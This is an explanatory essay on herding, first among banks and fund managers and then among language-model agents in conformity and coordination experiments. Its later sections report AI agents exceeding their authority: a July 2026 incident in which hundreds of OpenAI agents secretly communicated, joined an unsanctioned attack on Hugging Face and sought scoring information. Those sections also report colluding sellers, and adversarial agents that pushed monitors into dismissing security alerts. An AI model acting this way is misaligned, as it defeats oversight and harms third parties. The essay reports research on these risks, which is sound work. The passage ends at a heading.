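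Another explanation is that the bankers didn't realise they were gambling, in which case they weren't counting on a rescue. Prince told the inquiry that $40 billion of top-rated, "zero risk paper" on a $2 trillion balance sheet would not have caught his attention, according to HousingWire. Mother Jones' *Citi's Fallen Gurus Repent* reports that Citigroup officials saw little danger in the bank's "super-senior" securities, which were backed by pools of mortgages and supposed to be the last to lose money.

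Such mistakes can still draw in banks that understand the risk. In the 20-bank example, if ten banks gamble by mistake, each of the other ten gains by joining them, because an eleventh risky bank is enough to trigger a rescue. Farhi and Tirole therefore suggest reading their model as an account of how a crowd can amplify other people's mistakes. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the inquiry's findings, one speaker blamed a widespread breakdown of basic protections for consumers, investors and taxpayers. Weak rules would have made gambling easier, whatever the bankers' motives.

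### Do banks copy each other's risks?

It is hard to tell from banks' accounts whether they copy each other. Banks in the same country face the same interest rates and the same property market, so they may take similar risks without paying attention to their rivals. If two banks do respond to each other, it is also hard to tell which is influencing the other.

Silva (2019), in *Strategic Liquidity Mismatch and Financial Sector Stability*, addressed this problem by using banks with foreign owners. Suppose a French group owns a bank in Portugal. The group's general policy affects how much risk its Portuguese bank takes, but should have no direct effect on that bank's local competitors. If the competitors take more risk after the French group does, they are probably responding to the bank it owns. This inference could still be wrong if something else affected both the group and the competitors,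 though Silva allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same year.

The study covered 1,584 commercial banks in the mostly rich countries of the OECD from 1999 to 2014. It measured how far each bank paid for hard-to-sell assets with money that could be withdrawn quickly. When competitors' figures rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between banks), a bank increased its own figure by up to 28%. The effect was concentrated in banks that were already riskier and had less capital.

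Banks copied their competitors only when those competitors were taking more risk, as one would expect if they were hoping for a joint rescue, because a bank gains nothing by matching its rivals' caution. Silva also mentions two other possible motives. Banks may be learning from each other, but then they should copy caution as well. The second motive is harder to rule out: managers' pay may depend on how they do compared with rivals, which could make them chase rivals' profits in good times.

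Silva also found that stronger copying was associated with an increase of up to 7% in a bank's own default risk and up to 13% in risk to the financial system. So copying doesn't seem to have made the individual bank safer, unless the measure of default risk left out the value of an expected rescue.

Other results are less clear. In *Liquidity risk in banking*, Bonfim and Kim (2012) studied European and North American banks from 2002 to 2009. Simple measures suggested that banks were moving together before the crisis, but once the researchers allowed for banks influencing each other, only the largest clearly copied their peers. The published version, *Liquidity Risk and Collective Moral Hazard* (Bonfim and Kim, 2019), reports "strong and robust evidence" of banks influencing each other, without limiting the claim to the largest.

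The 2012 result does not fit the theory well. A very large bank may expect a rescue even if it fails alone, so it has less reason to take the same risks as other banks. In another of Acharya and Yorulmazer's models, small banks have more reason to herd than large ones. Silva found that small banks copied small banks and large banks copied large ones. The studies give good evidence that banks influenced each other's risks, but much weaker evidence that they copied each other in the hope of a rescue.

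### Making every bank hold enough cash

Farhi and Tirole's remedy is a minimum liquidity requirement. Every bank must hold enough cash, or assets it can quickly turn into cash, to survive a shock at normal interest rates. With ρ at 0.6, that is 0.4 for each unit invested. No bank then needs a rescue, so cutting rates would do harm and bring no benefit. The banks know this, so they can't count on a rescue. Cao and Illing reach the same conclusion with a different model, in which banks that invest too much in hard-to-sell assets force the central bank to lend at low rates.

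The rule doesn't always have to cover every bank. In the 20-bank example, requiring ten banks to hold safe positions is enough. At most ten others can then gamble, which is too few to trigger a rescue, so each of them does better by staying safe. Farhi and Tirole similarly argue that if regulation is expensive, it should concentrate on the banks that the authorities would be most tempted to save.

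Breaking up large banks wouldn't help in their model, because many small banks can fail together just as a few large ones can. Paying banks to hold cash would make matters worse, because they would use the subsidy to grow and the authorities would have more to lose by letting them fail. Regulators also have to check what banks count as safe. Farhi and Tirole (2009), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch and Systemic Bailouts*, an earlier version of the paper, point out that a bank could meet the requirement with assets that become worthless in a crisis. It has more reason to do so if other banks do the same, because they would all need rescuing at once.

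Banks that have all become safe would still gain by going back to gambling together, unlike drivers who have all slowed down. The banks therefore have a reason to lobby against the rule and look for ways around it, so the authorities need to keep enforcing it.

After the crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from many countries, drew up rules known as Basel III. One of them, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Countries began to phase it in from 2015. In a 2012 paper, Bonfim and Kim objected that the new liquidity rules mostly treated banks in isolation, and proposed stricter ones for the largest banks. In Farhi and Tirole's model, rules for individual banks are enough if they prepare banks for a shock that hits all of them at once. Assets that would get a bank through its own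 bad month may not be enough when every other bank is trying to sell the same ones.

Governments can also try to make rescues less likely. Silva recommends a credible "bail-in", which makes a failing bank's creditors bear losses before the public does. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 stopped the Federal Reserve from setting up emergency lending to save a single failing company, but still allows lending programmes that are open to many. The law therefore does much less to discourage firms from taking the same risks together than to discourage one firm from gambling alone.

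Regulators also dealt with the kind of lending Prince said he had meant. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, three US agencies issued joint guidance in 2013 that set minimum expectations for leveraged lending, which is lending to heavily indebted companies. Two of the agencies withdrew it in December 2025. By then, some of this lending had moved from banks to private funds. According to White & Case's *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit*, the guidance and the rules on bank capital, which didn't cover those funds, helped push it there. If enough of these funds took the same risks and got into trouble together, the authorities might have to decide whether to rescue them too.

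## Investors and AI traders that follow the market

Banks may copy their rivals partly because their managers' pay depends on how the bank compares with those rivals. People who invest other people's money have the same motive, though they usually have no hope of a rescue. A fund manager who loses money can blame the market if every other fund is losing too, but may lose clients or a job if no other fund is. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that, according to worldly wisdom, "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

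### Why a shared mistake does less damage

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that it can be reasonable for clients and employers to judge people this way, though it may sound like prejudice. In their model, some managers are skilled and some aren't, and nobody knows which, including the managers. Skilled managers receive useful information about an investment and the others receive noise. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and employers then judge them by their choices and the result.

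The argument depends on skilled managers each seeing "a piece of the same truth", as Moreno de Barreda put it in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (2011). They therefore tend to be right together and, when something unpredictable happens, wrong together, while unskilled managers make unrelated mistakes. So a manager who is wrong along with someone else could easily be skilled, but one who is wrong alone probably isn't.

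In this invented example, half of all managers are skilled, and an investment is equally likely to succeed or fail. Skilled managers all see the same forecast, which is right 80% of the time. Each unskilled manager effectively guesses at random. If employers treat each choice as an honest forecast, they can calculate the chance that the second manager is skilled.

| Second manager's choice | Turned out right | Turned out wrong |
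|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

The 46% comes from four equally common pairings of managers. Both managers are wrong 20% of the time when both are skilled, 10% when only the first or only the second is skilled, and 25% when neither is. The second manager is skilled in two of these pairings, one where both are skilled and one where only the second is. So if both are wrong, the chance that the second is skilled is (20 + 10) ÷ (20 + 10 + 10 + 25), or 46%. If only the second manager is wrong, they can't both be skilled, and the chance falls to 13%.

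Suppose the first manager has invested and the second has an unfavourable forecast. The two forecasts cancel out, so success and failure are equally likely. A second manager who stays out will be either right alone or wrong alone, and can expect employers to put the chance that he or she is skilled at 33% on average. One who invests can expect about 56%. If employers realise that second managers always copy, they will learn nothing from the copying and keep their estimate at 50%, which is still much better for the manager than 33%.

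In this example, a manager who succeeds alone looks slightly better than one who fails alongside another manager, so Keynes's remark doesn't quite hold. It would hold if skilled managers were right only 60% of the time. A manager who failed alongside another would then have a 57% chance of being skilled, compared with 40% for one who succeeded alone. When even skilled managers are often wrong, agreeing with another manager is better evidence of skill than being right.

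Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would copy each other in this way only if skilled managers' errors were related. *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on their paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), showed that related errors are necessary only in special cases, such as when success and failure start out equally likely. Suppose instead that success has a 60% chance and skilled managers' errors are unrelated. After the first manager invests and the second gets an unfavourable forecast, success is still 60% likely, so investing is the better way to look skilled. The second manager will invest even if clients would lose twice as much from failure as they would gain from success, and would therefore lose money on average.

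In that version, though, a mistake damages a manager's reputation equally whether or not anyone else makes it. The first manager's choice only changes the odds of being right. Managers get the kind of safety in numbers that protects the fast driver on the motorway only if their errors are related, because a shared mistake then does less damage to each manager's reputation. Clients lose out in both versions because they are paying for a judgement that the second manager ignores.

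### Copying because others may know more

Investors with no reputation to protect may also copy each other. In the information cascade models of Banerjee and of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, people invest their own money and only want to be right.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or nothing, and anyone can buy or sell it at 50. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders get hints that the asset will be worth 100, so they buy. The third gets a hint that it will be worthless, but the three hints together still leave a 70% chance that it will be worth 100, so the third trader buys too. Because the third trader would have bought with either hint, later traders learn nothing from that purchase. They are all in the same position as the third, so they buy whatever their own hints say.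 If the asset is worthless, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two hints are both wrong and every later trader buys.

Publishing all the hints would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop managers from copying others to protect their careers, which they may do even when an investment looks bad.

The cascade also requires the price to stay at 50. If the price rose to reflect the first two purchases, it would reach about 84. A third trader with a bad hint would value the asset at only 70, and so would sell. Copying can therefore be profitable when prices adjust slowly, but not when they fully reflect every trade.

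### Fund managers in the technology bubble

At the end of the 1990s, some fund managers who refused to follow the market suffered heavily for it. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) studied the 20% of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to the companies' sales. These technology stocks roughly quadrupled in price in about two years to March 2000, then lost more than half of those gains by the end of the year.

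Julian Robertson, who ran the hedge fund firm Tiger Management, refused to invest in the technology bubble. Tiger sold nearly all its technology stocks in 1999, and the returns of its Jaguar Fund suggest that it was betting on a fall. Clients started to leave. In October Tiger raised the notice period for withdrawals from three months to six, but clients still withdrew about 25% of the fund's assets in the last quarter. In March 2000, Robertson announced that the fund would close, just as technology stocks began to tumble.

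Soros Fund Management had also expected the bubble to burst, but its chief investment officer, Stanley Druckenmiller, later admitted that the firm had predicted this too early. In the third quarter of 1999, the firm raised technology stocks from less than 20% to about 60% of its stock portfolio. Its Quantum Fund attracted new money while prices kept rising and lost clients when they fell, but the fund survived.

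For these two managers, joining the bubble late was safer than acting too early on the correct view that technology stocks were overpriced. But they are only two cases, which Brunnermeier and Nagel chose because they had complete records of the money flowing in and out of the managers' funds. Omega Advisors, another large manager, also held relatively little technology stock, but it outlasted the bubble by many years.

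Brunnermeier and Nagel also examined the reported stock holdings of 53 hedge fund managers. In March 2000, technology stocks made up 31% of these managers' combined holdings, compared with 21% of the whole market. The reports left out bets on falling prices, so the researchers checked the funds' returns for signs of them and found that such bets hadn't cancelled out the exposure to technology.

These managers don't seem to have been fooled. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar stocks by about 4.5% a quarter, though some of that could be luck, since the data cover only twelve quarters. They also tended to sell in time, cutting their average stake in a technology company from 0.54% of its shares one quarter before its price peaked to 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, and they kept selling after that.

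This counts against the idea that they bought technology stocks to protect their careers. A manager who only wanted to avoid standing out would have held about as much technology as the market did. Holding 50% more than that looks more like an attempt to profit from the bubble, although some managers may have been keeping up with other hedge funds. Tiger's fate shows that staying out was dangerous, but we can't tell from the holdings that the other managers bought technology stocks for safety.

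Even a manager who was certain that prices were too high couldn't have brought them down alone. The largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion of capital, or 0.4% of the $5 trillion that Nasdaq stocks were worth in 1999. In a theory by Abreu and Brunnermeier, a bubble like this lasts until enough investors sell at about the same time, so each does better to hold the stocks until the others are ready to sell. Whoever still holds the stocks when the others sell bears most of the loss.

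### Language models in a herding experiment

Software now makes or advises on some of these decisions, and regulators worry that it too will follow the crowd. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk" (Treasury & Risk, *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, 2025). Later that year two Federal Reserve economists tested whether language models herd (Hansen and Lee, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025).

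They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran on 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. The setup closely resembles the cascade example. An asset is worth 100 or nothing, each trader's private hint is right 70% of the time, and eight traders take turns. Before seeing their hint, traders state what they would do if it were good and if it were bad. A trader who would buy in either case is ignoring the hint, and is herding if most earlier trades were also purchases.

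The experiment had two main versions. In the first, the price adjusted fully after each trade, so ignoring a hint was never profitable. In the second, the price adjusted slowly, as if the price-setter doubted that the traders knew anything, so following the others was sometimes profitable. Hansen and Lee gave the same instructions to four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. A revised version of the paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), gives the full breakdown for the human traders.

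| Share of decisions | People, fast prices | Models, fast prices | People, slow prices | Models, slow prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on a good hint and sold on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed the majority whatever the hint | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Went against the majority whatever the hint | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

(In the remaining decisions, traders mostly chose not to trade on one or both hints.)

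The models herded less than the professionals, but the professionals didn't herd much either. Avoiding herding was partly a mistake, because when prices adjusted slowly, herding would have been the most profitable choice in more than a third of the models' decisions, and they never chose it.

Their written reasoning shows why, since in nearly two-thirds of the passages the model estimated the asset's value from the hint alone and ignored what other traders had done. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good hint and 30 with a bad one, so it chose to buy on the good hint and sell on the bad one. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought in both cases.

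A firm that used such a model for trading would try to correct this, so Hansen and Lee ran another version in which they told the models when herding was profitable. With slow prices, the models then herded in 47% of decisions and earned about four times as much on average. Whether an AI trader herds may depend more on its owner's instructions than on its general temperament.

Other experiments give mixed results. The models in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tended to price assets close to their real value, which suggests fewer bubbles. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings included in their prompts. In TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 AI investors, optimism spread among the investors and produced bubbles. Hansen and Lee tested models from 2024 and early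 2025, and newer ones may be better at learning from other people's trades. If so, they would herd more when herding was profitable.

### Copies that act alike without copying

AI traders could all do the same thing without paying attention to each other. If many firms use the same model, their traders may interpret news in the same way. Hansen and Lee call this model monoculture and treat it as a separate problem, which their experiment wasn't designed to measure. They credit the warning to 2024 work by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and by the economists Danielsson and Uthemann.

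Like banks that all lend to the same industry, firms that share a model go wrong at the same time, even if no single firm goes wrong more often. If the model misreads a certain kind of news 30% of the time, every firm that uses it in the same way will misread that news together. Ten firms whose models had the same error rate but made unrelated errors would almost never all misread it at once. A firm that checks only its own model's accuracy won't detect this difference.

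The firms could still lose more money by using the same model, because ten firms selling at once will get a worse price than one selling alone. Copying the others then raises a firm's local risk, which is the opposite of what happens on the motorway. But the person who chose the model may be safer, since they are unlikely to be fired for buying what every competitor bought.

Real cases will fall between these extremes. Different models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are probably related. Two copies of one model can still differ if their owners give them different data or instructions. In one market simulation described in the survey, agents with similar prompts made similar trades. According to Hansen and Lee, *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) found that language models' answers varied less than people's in a laboratory experiment on price forecasts.

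In Hansen and Lee's study, the good and bad hints were originally white and blue. When the researchers made red the good hint and green the bad one, reversing the colours' usual meanings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad hints and selling on good ones. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't affected. If every firm in a market had been using the older model, they would all have made the same mistake at once, even if none could see the others' trades.

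Hansen and Lee suggest that traders who rely on private information will react to events in more varied ways, which would make markets more stable. That is true only if their information differs. In the experiment, each trader received a separate hint. With slow prices, three of the four models followed their hints every time, which stopped them from herding. If they had all received the same hint, they would all have made the same trade.

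Researchers can distinguish imitation from shared errors by hiding other traders' activity from the agents. If the agents still trade alike, they aren't imitating each other. Using a wider range of models would help reduce shared errors, but it wouldn't stop different models from following the same crowd. Researchers have ways to measure how often investors trade in the same direction, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied them to AI agents in live markets, and none that had recorded coordination between agents at different firms.

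### Does an AI trader have a career to protect?

An AI agent has no salary, and it doesn't need another job if its owner stops using it. When Hansen and Lee made the experimental currency worthless, or worth a million pounds a unit, the models' choices hardly changed. Telling them to act as professional traders didn't make them herd either. But nobody in the experiment compared the traders with one another or withdrew money from the ones who fell behind. The experiment therefore can't show how a model would behave if its instructions made other traders' results matter.

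A firm that runs an AI trading agent may fear losing clients and instruct the agent accordingly, for instance never to fall more than 10 percentage points behind the market. At the end of September 1999, technology stocks made up 17% of the US market, and by February 2000 they had nearly doubled. If an agent had owned none of them and all other stocks had stayed flat, it would have reached that limit once technology stocks had risen by 59%. They would then have made up about 25% of the market, so the agent would have had to put that share of its money into them to avoid falling further behind.

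Such an agent would buy overpriced stocks late in a bubble even if it didn't care about its reputation and judged their value correctly. If many firms set the same limit, their agents would all have to buy at about the same time, which would push prices up further and force agents with looser limits to buy too. A limit on losses can similarly make a falling market fall further. If agents must sell any stock that drops by 10%, the first sales push its price down and trigger more.

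Limits like these can be useful, since they also stop a faulty agent from losing everything on one bet. But when a firm says that keeping close to the market makes its agent safer, it should say who is safer. Buying technology stocks in early 2000 would have helped a firm keep its clients, but those clients would have lost money in the crash. A firm could give its agent more freedom by asking clients to commit their money for longer, although six months' notice wasn't enough to save Tiger.

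## Do groups of language-model agents adopt unsafe habits?

An AI trader may follow the market because its owner has told it not to fall behind. Language models also copy each other without being given a reason, and several research teams have measured how often. Whether copying makes an agent safer is a separate question, and the answer affects what would stop the copying. An agent that copies out of habit may stop once it thinks more carefully, but if the risky choice really is safer for it in that group, more thought will only confirm that the choice is safer.

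### Copying a wrong answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after actors had all given the same wrong answer. People often went along with the actors. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, ran similar tests on AI models from four families that can interpret images. On their own, the models matched lines and colours correctly. The researchers then showed them up to ten wrong answers, supposedly from earlier participants. Most models gave the wrong answer more often as the number of participants grew, and some eventually gave it nearly every time. In one model, the effect almost disappeared when half of the earlier answers were correct.

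The models copied more when the task was harder, which can be a sensible way to use information. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a model's own judgement is right 99% of the time. Five others, each right 70% of the time and working independently, all disagree with it. Its own answer still has a 59% chance of being right, so it should keep it. If the task is so hard that its own judgement is right only 60% of the time, that chance falls to 2%, and it should follow the others. (Five copies of one model would be much weaker evidence.)

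A model that copied others only because they might be better informed would copy less when it was more confident, but Bellina and colleagues found no consistent effect of confidence after accounting for difficulty. Most of their models also conformed more when their answers were public, although an audience doesn't make the other participants better informed. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports the same for four of six models, and also that conformity could grow when a model expected a later evaluation or a continuing relationship with the group. These social pressures resemble the teasing that kept some hockey players from wearing helmets.

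The size of the effect varies widely. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 models on nine sets of questions, after seven other participants had all given the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 13.3% of trials. This figure fell to 6.7% when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering, and rose to 17.4% when the prompt identified both the model and the other participants as AI assistants.

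Soffer and colleagues also added one participant who gave the correct answer. In Asch's experiments, such an ally greatly reduced conformity. For the language models, an ally from the same group as the majority made no difference. If the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally didn't, conformity rose to 21.4%. One well-behaved agent from another company might therefore not weaken a bad habit among agents that share a model, and might even strengthen it.

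In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), by contrast, the models almost completely ignored a unanimous wrong majority. When the researchers named the psychological experiment in the prompt, two Llama models still didn't conform, but gpt-oss-120B then conformed very often. Some of the conformity in other studies may therefore come from models recognising a famous experiment and producing the expected result.

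*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models also conform, including every leading model it tested. They mostly adopted answers close to the ones they would have given anyway, and almost never adopted answers far from their own. Ten other participants often had no more influence than five. The paper suggests that a group could move a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps. For example, a model that would refuse to skip all its safety checks might agree to skip one, and later another.

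A group can also keep a habit that most of its members privately reject. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents private beliefs and let them follow a group conversation. In all eight models, agents often voiced agreement with a position they privately opposed. They still did so in 52% to 92% of cases after the researchers removed the instruction to fit in and the statement about what the group believed. When asked privately what share of the others opposed the position, the agents gave estimates 14 to 38 percentage points below the true figure of 80%. Publishing the results of a secret ballot would correct that mistake.

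### How a population gets stuck

When agents copy each other repeatedly, a small majority can grow into a lasting one. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated this with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on subjects from cats and dogs to immigration. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it which opinion each of the others supported and asked it to choose. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and were offered no reward for agreeing.

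The researchers describe the state of a group by m, which is the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the total. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. The chance that the next agent supports A is:

P(m) = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The formula adds the group's majority to the model's own bias, h, which is positive if the model leans towards A and negative if it leans towards B. It then multiplies the sum by β, the strength of the pull towards the majority, and converts the result into a probability using tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The formula fitted almost all the models and opinions well.

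For example, if β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time.

| Share of the group supporting B | Chance that the next agent chooses B | Direction of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | Towards A |
| 70% | 69% | Towards A, slowly |
| 75% | 77% | Towards B |
| 90% | 92% | Towards B |
| 100% | 96% | Settles at 94% for B |

Support for B grows whenever the chance in the middle column is larger than the share on the left. The tipping point is about 72%. A group that starts above it ends up with 94% supporting B, even though every agent leans towards A. If the bias were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the chance of choosing B would be smaller than its current share at every level of support above a small minority that persists by chance, so the group would always return to A.

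De Marzo and colleagues found both patterns. They gave 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B a choice between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly divided always moved to self-identification. When 70% supported biological classification at the start, some groups settled on it and others on self-identification. When 90% did, virtually all groups settled on it. Given a choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the Gemma agents always ended up supporting renewables. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B didn't get stuck on either side of the gender question.

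The researchers calculated that groups could get stuck on the opinion they leaned against for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with a ChatGPT model. They tested their formula on 20 pairs for each model by starting groups with 95% support for that opinion. The formula correctly distinguished the groups that stayed with the opinion from those that moved back.

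A few agents that never change their minds can push a group past its tipping point. In the example with β at 2 and h at 0.2, the researchers' formula implies that about 20 agents that always support B would tip 50 ordinary agents away from A. The group would then stay with B after the 20 had left. Only about three agents that always support A could bring it back, because the model is biased towards A.

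In one simulation, 35 stubborn agents moved 50 ordinary ones to favour biological classification, and the group kept that opinion after the stubborn agents had gone. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present. For the opinions on which groups got stuck most easily, adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group was sometimes enough to shift it. An attacker might need even fewer, since agents respond to the opinions they see, and a few very active accounts can look like a majority.

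De Marzo and colleagues call these stuck groups misaligned, meaning only that a group has settled on the opinion it is biased against. Neither answer is unsafe in the choice between cats and dogs, or in many of the political questions. They also inferred each model's bias from its answers in a group, which may differ from its answers alone. They ran the ChatGPT model with minimal reasoning and the Gemini and Qwen models with none. Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' tests, so groups that reason first may be less likely to get stuck.

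The agents faced no penalty for choosing either opinion, so they weren't protecting themselves by joining the majority. The most direct way to prevent such copying is to have each agent decide before it sees what the others chose. That would help much less on the motorway, where a car still has to deal with the traffic around it.

### Groups that earn points for agreeing

Other researchers have given agents a reason to match each other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, paired agents at random from a group of 24 and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained points if they chose the same letter and lost points if they didn't. They could remember their last five meetings but didn't know they belonged to a larger group. Even so, with each of four models, the group came to agree on a letter. Three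 of the models took about 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when agents with no memory had shown no preference. Ashery and colleagues also added small groups of agents that always chose a different letter, and found that these small groups could get all the other agents to adopt it.

A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), tested four models on 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". It measured how each model responded to every possible memory of its last five meetings, then used those responses to simulate very large groups with little compute. Groups sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, developed one that single agents lacked, or reversed one. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight"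 to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Larger groups were more predictable. Individual GPT-4o agents had no clear preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98% and groups of 1,000 every time. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so even a slight tendency in how agents respond to each other decides the outcome. A company that tested groups of ten could see both outcomes and wrongly conclude that results would vary just as much in groups of a thousand.

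In this game, copying the majority does raise an agent's expected score. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50, so if 60% of partners say "her", an agent can expect 40 points for saying "her" and only 10 for "his". The choices are strategic complements, meaning that each word becomes a better choice as more partners use it, with a tipping point at half. But agents score the same whichever word the whole group settles on, so no group is trapped in a worse habit than the alternative. Flint and colleagues caution that the biases they measured are internal to the coordination task and don't directly correspond to conflict with human values.

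Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, used the same rewards in a setting where a habit could be dangerous. Twelve agents running on Llama 3.1 8B monitored a computer system for security threats. Each agent could escalate an alert to a person or dismiss it. The agents met in pairs, earning 100 points for making the same choice and losing 50 for making different ones. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some of the agents with ones that always dismissed alerts.

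The remaining agents then dismissed more alerts. In one scenario, three adversaries that gave reasons for their choices raised the honest agents' average chance of dismissing an alert by 21 percentage points. The increase disappeared when the honest agents could also read each other's reasons, but this defence wasn't reliable. In another scenario, attackers had less influence on agents that could read each other's reasons, but those agents dismissed more alerts even without an attack, so most of the group was dismissing alerts sooner.

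Unlike De Marzo and colleagues' stuck groups, these groups recovered. After the adversaries left, the average chance of dismissing an alert returned close to its old level, even after 30 rounds of pressure. The estimates suggest that the change faded because a rise of 10 percentage points in the group's dismissals raised an agent's own chance of dismissing by at most about 9 points. In the example with β at 2, the same rise could increase an agent's chance by up to 20 points, which can allow a majority to sustain itself. The estimate of 9 is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above 10. The choice of model may also matter, since Llama 3.1 8B didn't get stuck on gender in De Marzo and colleagues' tests either.

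An explicit rule appeared to help. In one version, each agent's instructions included a company policy that forbade dismissing an alert if a required record was missing. Agents working alone followed it almost perfectly, and groups without adversaries seldom broke it. But when six of the twelve agents always dismissed the alert, the others dismissed it more often if the six argued for doing so than if they gave no reasons. Such a rule therefore doesn't fully protect an agent from the group's influence.

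Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an unsafe shared habit, but agents lost nothing if a real attack got through. They also would have lost no points if they had all escalated together. In the main scenario, the evidence was so mixed that dismissing the alert wasn't clearly wrong. The experiment shows that a reward for agreement can spread a lax habit, but not what agents would do if that habit also hurt them.

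### Teams, markets and an unsanctioned attack

A team of agents can behave worse than a single agent even when its members don't copy each other much. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, Anthropic's Alignment Science blog) compared single agents with teams on ten business-consulting tasks and two programming tasks. In each task, doing well for the business conflicted with behaving ethically. Across all 12, the teams did better for the business and worse on ethics.

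In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered that predatory. Instead, it proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. On scales from 0 to 1, it scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of agents running on the same model proposed targeting customers in low-income areas and automatically offering to refinance their loans. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

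Much of the difference came from how the teams divided the work. For example, an agent responsible only for financial projections would finish them without considering how the plan would affect borrowers. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. An agent that held a safer standard could therefore lose influence by objecting, but the researchers didn't test whether agents kept quiet to avoid this. Giving one agent responsibility for the whole plan, with the power to stop it, would address the division of work more directly than discouraging imitation. The gap in ethics on the consulting tasks also depended on the model, and was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5.

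Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, separated failures caused by social influence from those caused by incentives. In some of their simulations, agents discussed a question under a moderator and drifted towards the majority view, though they had nothing to gain from doing so. This happened even when the moderator had initially opposed that view and better-informed agents disagreed with it.

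In other simulations, agents benefited from harmful behaviour. Agents selling goods kept prices high without any explicit means of coordinating, and agents competing for cheap computing time helped each other jump the queue. Like the banks that gamble together, they gained while others lost. Warnings against collusion or unfairness often failed when the agents still benefited from the behaviour and nothing enforced the rule. This is the best evidence from these studies that instructions alone may not be enough to stop a bad habit that benefits an agent.

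In a real incident in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, includes an AI-assisted review of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 appeared to want information about how their work was scored, and 21 appeared to want to help their peers or the group. The report doesn't conclude that agents joined simply because others had.

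Imitation may still have played a part. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that OpenAI's researchers showed one agent's reasoning, in which it justified continuing by noting "peers doing it". Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, cautions that it is unclear how strong this influence was. Agents were unlikely to find the others unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that did may have been more willing than most to follow. Self-protection doesn't explain the behaviour well either, since METR found that some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest.

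### The missing experiment

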